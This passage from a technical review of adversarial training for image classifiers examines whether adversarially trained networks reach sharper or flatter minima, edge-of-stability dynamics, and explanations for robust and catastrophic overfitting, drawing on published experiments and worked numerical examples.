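| Final training loss | No figures | No figures | Plotted only | No figures; training accuracy 99.0% at ε = 0, 63.8% at 8/255 |
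| Normalization | None | Filter | Loss at random weights | Filter |

Perturbation strength probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the bound Yao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 lies between two of the bounds for which Liu and colleagues found sharper weights. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it either, since Yao's group and Prabhu's group both started from a trained network and reached opposite conclusions.

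The choice of loss is a better candidate. Liu and colleagues and Yamada's group measure each network's curvature on the loss it was trained to minimize. Between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255, both the weights and the function being differentiated change, so a larger eigenvalue could come from either. The standard network also fits its own loss much more closely, which lowers the curvature of that loss. Both factors can make adversarial training look sharper even if it reaches the same region of weight space as standard training.

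If Yao and colleagues used the clean loss for both networks, their comparison avoids the change of function, but the restarted learning rate is still a problem. Walter and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction, a higher final-layer trace on the clean loss. That trace sums all the eigenvalues for one layer, so it is compatible with a smaller largest eigenvalue over the whole network.

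Batch normalization could also affect these measurements. Residual networks normally contain it, and it rescales the output of each filter to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights of such a filter by ten then leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100. The raw eigenvalues that Liu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 could therefore rise with ε simply because the weights shrink. Shrinking weights can't fully explain the rise, because Yamada and colleagues used filter normalization and found a change in the same direction. The CIFAR-10 network on which Yao and colleagues tested adversarial training had no batch normalization, although the ReLU rescaling described by Dinh and colleagues still applies to it.

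Later work has improved the measures of flatness more than the comparison between standard and adversarial training. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) designed average-case and worst-case measures of flatness in the adversarial loss that don't depend on the scale of the weights, and used them to compare variants of adversarial training. Feng and Paudice tracked the sharpness of networks with standard and adversarial training, but measured each network on the loss it was trained on.

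None of these studies reports the comparison that would separate the effects. Such a study would train two deep networks from the same initial weights with the same learning-rate schedule, one on clean inputs and one on adversarial inputs, then measure each network's Hessian on both the clean loss and the adversarial loss at the same ε. It would also report the loss values, the sizes of the weights, and a scale-invariant measure alongside the raw eigenvalues.

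We can make this comparison exactly in logistic regression. We again use the small dataset in which one example in ten is mislabelled, with a Euclidean bound of ε = 1. The table gives the largest eigenvalue at both solutions, first in raw units and then multiplied by ‖w‖² to measure changes relative to the size of the weights.

| Loss measured at both solutions | Standard, raw | Adversarial, raw | Standard, relative | Adversarial, relative |
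|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.360 | 0.548 | 0.435 | 0.364 |
| Adversarial loss, inputs fixed | 0.200 | 0.257 | 0.241 | 0.171 |
| Adversarial loss, inputs free to change | 0.293 | 0.452 | 0.353 | 0.300 |

In raw units, the adversarially trained solution is sharper whenever both solutions are measured on the same loss. When each is measured on its own training loss with the inputs fixed, as Liu and colleagues do, the adversarially trained solution is flatter, at 0.257 compared with 0.360 for standard training. It is also flatter in every row relative to the size of the weights. Deep networks needn't follow this pattern, and Liu and colleagues found the opposite order in their own-loss comparison. But in this example, which solution is flatter depends on the choice of loss and on the normalization, and the published measurements on deep networks differ in both.

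## Sharpness during full-batch training

In standard training, the final sharpness depends heavily on the step size. This is clearest with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the whole training set. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness during full-batch training with and without adversarial inputs, and found that it ended much lower with adversarial training. Their experiments are the main recent evidence that adversarial training leads to flatter solutions.

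### The edge of stability

Gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, where η is the step size. For the one-weight loss ½ax², the gradient is ax, so each step turns x into

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be positive and below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. If the curvature is 190, each step lands on the other side of the minimum at 0.9 times the previous distance. If it is 210, each step lands on the other side at 1.1 times the previous distance, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. On a quadratic loss with many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent therefore becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η.

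In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training drives networks up to this threshold and keeps them there. In one run, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, and its sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the leading eigenvector, farther each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

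Gradient descent would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but the network recovered. Its sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and its loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

The step size limits how high sharpness rises. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size η from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold. In a larger convolutional network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They don't know why sharpness tends to rise and don't claim that it affects generalization.

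The final sharpness of a network trained with full-batch gradient descent reflects the step size η at least as much as the data or the architecture. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/η as a universal threshold for this method. But *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that on other non-convex problems, such as matrix factorization, sharpness often ends further below 2/η. Low final sharpness can therefore occur without adversarial training.

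### Sharpness under attack

Feng and Paudice trained four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each of four classes. The networks were a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a residual network (ResNet) and a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Each network had between 293,000 and 854,000 weights. Feng and Paudice trained them all with squared error instead of cross-entropy because it shows the edge of stability most clearly.

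The adversarial inputs came from FGSM, with per-pixel bounds of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and from a one-step Euclidean version with bounds of 28/255, 70/255 and 112/255. Feng and Paudice chose bounds smaller than the usual 8/255 and 127/255 because they wanted to compare sharpness, not to build the most robust network. The smallest step size was 0.005, which puts the threshold at 400.

Under standard training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around 2/η in every case except the MLP with the smallest step size. Under adversarial training, it also rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice plot these curves but give no final values. They found the same pattern with PGD, with 600 or 800 training images, and on SVHN.

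The leading eigenvector was recomputed every 100 steps, and between recomputations the curvature was measured along the most recent one. No direction has more curvature than the leading eigenvector, so these intermediate values can be too low if the eigenvector turns quickly. Each recomputation corrects this underestimate, so the underestimate can't explain a decline over a whole run.

The loss function changes during adversarial training because each step uses new adversarial inputs. To test whether this change alone lowered sharpness, Feng and Paudice trained the CNN with small random perturbations instead of attacks. Sharpness then behaved much as it did in standard training.

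The control rules out small random perturbations as the cause, but, as in logistic regression, a random perturbation changes the loss far less than an attack of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attack's effect can be up to 55 times larger. A stronger control would use random perturbations large enough to change the loss as much as the attack does.

### A model with two weights

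To explain the decline, Feng and Paudice adapted a model from *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022), which used it to study standard training. The model has two weights, x and y, and predicts y(x + z) for an input z. The only training example is z = 0 with target 0, so the prediction on it is xy. The loss is the Huber loss ℓ(s), which equals ½s² when |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − ½ otherwise.

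In standard training, the loss ℓ(xy) is zero whenever x = 0 or y = 0, so both axes consist entirely of minimizers. At a point (0, y) the sharpness is y². Suppose that training starts with y > x > 0 and with y² − x² above 2/η. While the steps are small compared with the distance to the y-axis, y² − x² hardly changes, so the path reaches the axis at a point where y² is above 2/η. Close to the axis, each step is approximately

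x → (1 − ηy²)x and y → (1 − ηx²)y

Since y² exceeds 2/η, x keeps jumping across the axis instead of settling. Each jump also makes y slightly smaller. Once y² falls below 2/η, the jumps shrink and x goes to zero. Ahn and colleagues prove that the final sharpness is at most 2/η and, for the Huber loss, only a bounded amount below it.

In adversarial training, the input can move by any d with |d| ≤ c. The worst d pushes x + d as far from zero as possible, which gives the loss

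max over |d| ≤ c of ℓ((x + d)y) = ℓ((|x| + c)|y|)

The points (0, y) with y ≠ 0 are no longer minimizers, because the adversarial loss there, ℓ(c|y|), is positive. The minimizers are now the points (x, 0), for any x. Their sharpness is (|x| + c)², which can be arbitrarily large, so the final sharpness depends on where along this line the path ends.

From the same start, the path again approaches x = 0 while y is still large, of order 1/√η. The adversarial loss has a V-shaped kink at x = 0, so x keeps jumping across it. Each jump is at most about ηy, which is of order √η, so x stays within that distance of zero.

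Under attack, y keeps falling even when x is almost zero, whereas in standard training y stops changing once x reaches zero. In the quadratic part of the loss, each step under attack multiplies y by 1 − η(|x| + c)², which is at most 1 − ηc², so y goes to zero while x remains of order √η or smaller. The final sharpness (|x| + c)² is then at most of order (√η + c)², or equivalently η + c².

With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, η + c² is 0.02 and 2/η is 200. The proposition leaves out constant factors, so 0.02 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The update rule gives a more precise answer for these values. The jumps in x shrink along with y, so x also goes to zero and the sharpness approaches c² = 0.01.

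The proposition assumes that c is a fixed positive constant and that η is small enough for the given c and starting point. The starting point must satisfy the conditions described above, with y > x > 0 and y² − x² larger than 2/η by a fixed factor. The path must also never land on x = 0 or on the boundary between the two parts of the Huber loss.

This starting condition matters much more in adversarial training. In the standard model x and y are interchangeable, so assuming y > x loses no generality. The attack breaks this symmetry because it adds d only to x. If x starts larger than y, the worst d is always +c, and the adversarial loss is the standard loss with x + c in place of x. Sharpness then ends just below 2/η, as it does in standard training. The table below applies the update rule to two starting points with η = 0.01 and c = 0.1. Feng and Paudice don't report these cases.

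| Start (x, y) | Training | End (x, y) | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 18.7) | Standard | (0, 14.1) | Just below 200 |
| (10, 18.7) | Adversarial | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| (18.7, 10) | Standard | (14.1, 0) | Just below 200 |
| (18.7, 10) | Adversarial | (14.0, 0) | Just below 200 |

Even in this model, adversarial training doesn't always avoid the edge of stability. When it avoids that edge, large steps aren't the reason, because a path from (10, 18.7) would still run into the kink at x = 0 and slide along it to (0, 0) if the steps were very small.

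The model also favours flatness in a way that deep networks don't. Moving the input by d has exactly the same effect as moving the weight x by d, so the adversarial loss is the highest clean loss within a distance c in x. In a deep network, only some changes to the first layer are equivalent to a change in the input. When y reaches zero, the model ignores its input. This doesn't raise the loss here because the only target is zero, but a network that has to distinguish four classes can't ignore its input.

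### Why other studies found sharper weights

Liu and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalues rise with ε. Like the other group, they measured each network on its own training loss with the adversarial inputs held fixed, so neither choice can explain why the two groups disagree. Perturbation strength can't easily explain it either, because both groups used bounds of 2/255 and 4/255. The loss function and the batch size are more likely explanations.

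The confidence effect that Granziol described for cross-entropy doesn't arise with squared error, because the second derivative of that loss with respect to the network's output is constant. Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy this effect typically lowers sharpness at the end of standard training. An adversarially trained network that still has a sizeable loss should show a smaller drop. Cross-entropy can therefore leave the standard network flatter than the adversarially trained one, whereas squared error leaves the standard network's sharpness near 2/η. This could explain much of the disagreement, but neither group reports an experiment that changes only the loss function.

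Minibatches, the small samples of data used for each update, also lower the sharpness that standard training reaches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that each step follows a different loss with its own Hessian, so stability depends on how curvature varies between batches. Suppose that, for one weight, half the batches have a curvature of 290 and half have 10, with the same minimum. The average is 150, and full-batch descent with η = 0.01 is stable. But a minibatch step multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by −1.9 or 0.9, so one step of each kind leaves the weight 71% farther away.

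According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that batch sharpness settles at 2/η in minibatch training. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The sharpness of the full training loss stays lower. Standard training therefore has lower sharpness in a minibatch experiment such as Liu and colleagues' than in Feng and Paudice's, which leaves less room for adversarial training to end up below it.

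Step size still affects sharpness in minibatch training. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger steps and smaller batches led to lower sharpness. This strengthens the doubt about the restarted learning rate in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

It is also unclear from Feng and Paudice's experiments whether the decline would remain after correcting for weight size. Their ResNet and Vision Transformer contain normalization layers, so growing weights alone could lower the raw curvature. The MLP and CNN show the same trend without such layers, so this effect can't be the whole explanation. The 2/η threshold applies only to the largest eigenvalue, and the trace could behave differently.

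### An untested explanation for the decline

Part of the decline could come from curvature that the fixed-example Hessian omits. The stability of adversarial training depends on the full adversarial Hessian, but Feng and Paudice measured only the fixed-example part, so their results can't confirm or rule out this conjecture.

In the earlier one-weight example, the curvature is 1 when the input is fixed and 11 when it can change. Gradient descent on that adversarial loss is therefore unstable for any η above 2/11, or about 0.18, whereas the fixed-input curvature alone would put the limit at 2. At η = 0.18, training would be almost exactly at the edge of stability, but the sharpness measured with the input fixed would be 1, far below 2/η ≈ 11.1. If the curvature omitted by this measurement grows during training, the measured sharpness can fall even though the full sharpness stays close to 2/η.

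The behaviour of the loss fits this conjecture. On a smooth loss whose sharpness stays below 2/η, full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss at every step. But in Feng and Paudice's runs with η = 0.005, the adversarial loss began to oscillate when its sharpness did and kept oscillating while the sharpness declined. Something other than the measured curvature was probably disturbing the steps. FGSM's errors could be partly responsible, because they vary from step to step.

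Kinks in the adversarial loss could produce the same oscillation without extra curvature. Feng and Paudice prove this for adversarial logistic regression with a per-pixel bound. Their dataset has one example with a single large feature and a great many features smaller than the bound. The weights on the small features keep switching sign, so the loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training lasts and whatever constant step size it uses. The loss still tends to zero, and so does its curvature between the kinks. In standard logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step.

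The two-weight model is also evidence that omitted curvature isn't the only explanation. The worst d changes only when x changes sign, so the full and fixed-example Hessians agree everywhere except at the kink. Sharpness falls to 0.01 with either Hessian.

The sharpness of the full adversarial loss could be measured without differentiating through the attack. One could move the weights slightly in both directions along a vector, rerun the attack at each point, and divide the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the points. Repeating this as in power iteration would estimate the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian where the loss is smooth, and trying several distances would reveal kinks. If this eigenvalue stayed near 2/η while the fixed-example value fell, adversarial training would still be at the edge of stability. If both fell, the adversarial loss itself would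 have become flatter.

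## Robust overfitting in training experiments

Standard and adversarial training differ in their loss functions as well as in the weights they produce. Robust overfitting allows a cleaner comparison because it happens within a single adversarial training run. Early and late weights from that run share the same architecture, training data, loss function and perturbation bound, but the late weights do worse on adversarial test inputs. If flatness explains the decline, the loss should be sharper around the late weights.

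Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found robust overfitting on four datasets. In their main run, they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, with a per-pixel bound of 8/255 and ten PGD steps per update. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network misclassified 43.2% of adversarial test images, the lowest figure of the run. This robust error then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on adversarial training images kept falling.

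Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the model made about 50 fewer mistakes on clean images and about 820 more under attack. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the extra training would have seemed to help.

The table gives the error rates at the epoch with the lowest robust error ("best") and averaged over the last five epochs ("final").

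| Dataset | Perturbation bound | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Per-pixel, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | Euclidean, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Per-pixel, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
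| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | Per-pixel, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

Robust error rose in all eight settings, but clean error fell in only five. The ImageNet results are the most dramatic and the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training 50-layer residual networks released by another group. The final robust error under the per-pixel attack had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the last five epochs. They also give conflicting values for the Euclidean bound. They used an 18-layer residual network for most of the other settings.

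Some gap between best and final error would appear even without overfitting, because the lowest of 200 noisy measurements is usually lower than a typical one. Rice and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and using them to choose the epoch. At that epoch, their 18-layer network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest robust test error. Choosing the best epoch on the test set therefore explains very little of the gap on CIFAR-10.

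The learning rate is a bigger problem for studying flatness with these runs. On CIFAR-10, the best weights come from training at a learning rate of 0.01 and the final weights from training at 0.001. Smaller steps allow gradient descent to settle in sharper regions, so the final weights could be sharper for that reason alone.

### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the weights from before the decline. Rice and colleagues found that it made ordinary adversarial training as good as TRADES, then one of the strongest methods. TRADES minimizes the clean loss plus a penalty on the largest change in the network's predictions that a permitted perturbation can cause. Its inventors had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and the same twenty-step attack, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3%.

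Part of TRADES's advantage also came from early stopping. Its public code dropped the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concludes that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD-based adversarial training. Its comparison with TRADES is strong evidence because it holds the architecture and the attack fixed, but the claim about other methods rests on less direct comparisons. The conclusion covers only methods published by early 2020. Some later ones prevent the later decline in robust accuracy and also improve on the best epoch of ordinary adversarial training.

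Standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. The table shows robust error for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, each with the best setting Rice and colleagues found.

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masks a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
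| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Each penalty on the weights either left much of the overfitting in place or was so strong that the network fitted poorly. Larger networks overfitted too. When Rice and colleagues widened the network, its best and final robust errors both eventually improved, but a large gap remained between them.

Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks gives up some clean accuracy if the two peak at different times. In the main CIFAR-10 run, this lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point. Early stopping also does not explain why robust accuracy declines.

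### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with single-step attacks such as FGSM can fail much more abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, although the network may still classify FGSM images correctly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes one run in which a network trained with a bound of 16/255 collapsed at epoch 9.

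FGSM can fail badly when the loss is strongly curved. Suppose the loss changes by sin(1.5πt) when the input moves a fraction t of the permitted distance. The loss rises at first, so FGSM moves the input the full distance, where the loss is 1 lower than at the start. The highest loss, 1 above the start, is a third of the way along, and training on the FGSM input does nothing to lower it.

Lin links the collapse to training inputs of this kind, whose perturbations work against the attack's own objective. Suppressing them prevented catastrophic overfitting.

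Running PGD on a few training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network has adapted to a weak attack and a stronger one defeats it even on images it was trained on. Detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images, because performance on adversarial training images keeps improving while held-out performance declines.

Avoiding a collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM steps of 10/255 on a long schedule, the network eventually collapsed. With steps of 7/255 it did not, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A shorter run of 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, ended at 53.2%. Its success depended on choosing the right number of epochs, so it was a form of early stopping.

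After a collapse, the FGSM loss is no longer a usable estimate of the adversarial loss, so a Hessian computed on FGSM inputs could show a flat loss around weights that have no real robustness.

### Dependence on perturbation strength

Robust overfitting gets worse as the per-pixel bound ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with bounds of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Test accuracy under attack declined mildly at 2/255 and more severely at larger bounds, though the paper shows these results only as curves. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found no robust overfitting when ε was small.

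Above 8/255, the decline in percentage points shrinks again. Wei and colleagues report the following accuracies under attack, presumably with each network attacked at its own training bound.

| ε | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Decline in points | Decline relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

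The reversal looks less impressive in the last column, where each network lost about a tenth of its best accuracy. The networks trained with larger bounds had less accuracy to lose. Any explanation of robust overfitting therefore has to account for its near absence at small ε, but its apparent weakening above 8/255 deserves less weight.

Several of the curvature studies also found sharper weights at larger ε. This is consistent with sharpness causing robust overfitting, but a larger ε also changes many other things, including how well the network fits its training data.

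### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that late in training the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck", so they help the network rule out "cat" and "frog" but also raise the score of the wrong vehicle.

To measure the use of shared features, they split each class score into contributions from the features in the network's last layer. Feature j contributes gⱼW[i,j] to the score for class i, where gⱼ is the feature's value and W[i,j] is its weight for that class. They average these contributions over the adversarial test images of each class, which gives one vector per class, and compute the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors. Their measure is the sum of the positive similarities between different classes.

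For ε = 8/255, this sum rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the average similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10, counting negative values as zero. At 16/255, the sum peaked at 17.5 and fell to 8.4. At 2/255, the sum was about the same at the best and final epochs. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under a Euclidean bound, and in a small vision transformer.

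To explain the change, Wei and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Where a feature is present, it has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier puts weight w₁ on the class-specific features and w₂ on the shared ones. Training minimizes the average amount by which the best wrong class beats the right class under the worst perturbation, plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. The optimal weights are

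w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or zero if this is negative

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.72 when ε = 0. They fall to 0.40 and 0.12 at ε = 0.3, and to 0.20 and zero at ε = 0.4. The weight on the shared features, w₂, reaches zero first because training focuses on the highest-scoring wrong class, and random variation in the shared features raises that class's score.

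A classifier loses accuracy if it discards features that aren't class-specific. At ε = 0.4, the correct class beats a given wrong class under attack with probability 66% if the classifier uses only class-specific features, and 71% if it gives both kinds equal weight.

The model shows how reducing an adversarial loss can reduce accuracy under attack, but it can't explain the gap between performance on training and test images. Its loss is an average over the whole distribution, so there is no separate training set to overfit. To account for the gap, Wei and colleagues add that networks also memorize their training images together with the perturbations.

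Their experiments are mostly correlational too. The best evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities that another network assigns to each class. Distillation largely preserved the shared features and the accuracy under attack. But it changes the training labels for every image, so it could prevent overfitting in other ways and leave the shared features intact as a side effect.

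### Hard examples and noisy labels

Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, usually a one-hot label, which assigns probability 1 to a single class. If the original image lies near a decision boundary, the perturbed version may be too ambiguous to justify that certainty. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that networks memorize these hard examples late in training and so lose robustness on new images.

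Networks have the capacity to memorize adversarial training images. A wide residual network trained with TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on these images even when every label was random. Ordinary adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, but fitted almost all the adversarial training images when the labels were correct.

How hard an example is also seems to be a property of the data. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all training images by adversarial loss. The two rankings had a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.85, which means that, without ties, the networks agreed on which of two images was harder about 92% of the time. This does not show that memorizing the hard images causes the decline.

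An intervention provides stronger evidence. The method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image:

p ← 0.9p + 0.1f(x)

It then penalizes the network when its prediction on the perturbed image differs from this average. The network can still make confident predictions on easy images, but the penalty makes it harder for its confidence to jump on an image where its predictions have long been uncertain.

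Without temporal ensembling, an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD fell from 52.6% at the best epoch to 44.9% at the end of training. Temporal ensembling raised the best accuracy to 55.8% and the final accuracy to 54.8%. It also raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.8% to 49.6%, but lowered final clean accuracy by about 2 points.

Two comparisons in the same experiment help narrow down the cause. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes, however hard the image is. It reduced the decline only from 7.7 to 4.8 points, so discouraging confidence on all images isn't enough. Co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other to filter out noisy labels, reduced the decline to 0.8 points but lowered the best accuracy to 51.3%. The hard images apparently contain useful information, even though their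 labels contribute to the decline.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, develop the idea of noisy labels further. Suppose that many similar images originally belong to one class with certainty, and that a perturbation reduces the true probability of that class to 90%. Keeping the original label on all of them is then equivalent to mislabelling one in ten. For a perturbation that follows the gradient of the true class probability, they prove a lower limit on this noise. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

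noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)σ_m/L − (ε²/4)σ_M

q is the average probability of the assigned labels on the original images, L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M limit its curvature. For small ε, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images, but it eventually falls as ε increases further. The guarantee assumes that the class probability curves upwards in every input direction, which is a strong condition for real images. It supports the general idea better than it supports any particular noise level.

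In their most informative experiment, Chengyu Dong and colleagues removed the changing attack. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained a new network on these fixed images in the standard way. With a perturbation of 16/255, the test error fell and then rose, as in robust overfitting. It didn't rise when they trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255.

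Overfitting can therefore occur without searching for new adversarial inputs at every step, and without an adversarial loss whose worst inputs change with the weights. This means the omitted part of the adversarial Hessian can't be necessary for overfitting. But the experiment used a tenth of the usual training data and twice the usual perturbation, so it doesn't show how much of ordinary robust overfitting has the same cause.

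Actual labelling errors have a similar effect. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks memorized randomly assigned labels, their error under attack rose sharply with the share of wrong labels, while their clean test error rose much more slowly. A memorized mistake may affect predictions only in a small region around one image. A random test image will rarely fall in that region, but an attack can search for it. This could explain why clean error often stays low during robust overfitting.

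A larger perturbation bound ε should make memorization more common if it makes more labels inappropriate. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this with theory and experiments. It finds that hard examples become harder to learn as ε grows, and that adversarial training learns from them mainly by memorizing them.

### Examples with a small loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue that robust overfitting occurs because the network keeps fitting small-loss examples, which it already fits well, under a strong attack. They tested this by raising the loss on those examples during training, either by scaling the loss or by perturbing the weights. Both methods largely eliminated robust overfitting across several architectures and datasets.

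*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of training examples with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% after the first learning-rate drop. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 61%. With the weight-perturbation version of the remedy, the share was only about 20% at the end of training.

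This explanation and the one based on hard examples may describe the same images at different times, although they seem contradictory. A hard example has a large loss before the network memorizes it and a small loss afterwards. Recording each image's loss before and after the learning-rate drop would test this. If most of the new small-loss examples had a large loss before the drop, the two explanations would be compatible. Memorization of hard examples would be a less likely cause if those images were already among the easiest.

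Loss scaling prevented robust overfitting without directly perturbing the weights, so explicitly training for flatness isn't the only effective remedy. Loss scaling could still lead to flatter minima indirectly.

As the network grows more confident on its training images, the confidence effect that Granziol described should flatten the adversarial training loss. If the loss still becomes sharper during robust overfitting, something else must be sharpening it enough to outweigh this effect.

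### The learning-rate drop

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting begins soon after the first learning-rate drop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* by treating adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which perturbs the images. With a suitable configuration, the two stay in balance and robustness remains constant. A lower learning rate lets the trainer fit finer details, which breaks the balance.

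According to Wang and colleagues, the network then memorizes non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can change. For instance, an attack can add patterns typical of a cat to a picture of a dog, and a network that memorizes the result learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog". This association reduces the training loss but does not hold for new images.

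Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the strength of the trainer or the attacker to restore the balance between them. All three strategies greatly reduced robust overfitting. The result shows that the balance matters, but the other explanations also predict that limiting the trainer would limit memorization.

Robust overfitting can occur without an abrupt drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate in small steps, linearly, or along a cosine curve, robust overfitting still occurred, but more smoothly. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, it began before any drop, and in one run robust error started to rise after epoch 9. Chengyu Dong's group saw it on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate.

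A low learning rate could still be the cause, since the SVHN runs started at a tenth of the usual value. Rice and colleagues suggest that those runs had already passed the threshold at which overfitting begins. The evidence therefore favours a version of the imbalance theory in which small steps give the trainer too much power, even at a constant learning rate.

The learning rate drop also produces the best weights of the run. When Rice and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 0.1 to only 0.05, the lowest robust error was 49.3%. Reducing it to 0.01 gave 46.7%, and reducing it to 0.006 gave 46.0%. All the smoother schedules had a higher robust error at their best epoch than the abrupt drop did. Finer fitting seems to help while the network is still learning patterns that hold for new images, and to hurt once it has mostly specific training images left to learn.

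The decline in robust test performance may not be permanent. In the constant-rate run, the robust test error of a large network began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only got worse after its best epoch, and a small one improved throughout. In standard training with many wrong labels, test error also falls, rises and falls again, which is called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena, but their runs were too short to show the second fall. Chengyu Dong's group regard the second fall as further support for the noisy-label explanation.

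A constant learning rate would also be useful for testing flatness. If sharpness rose and fell with robust test error in such a run, a change in step size couldn't be the reason.

### More training data

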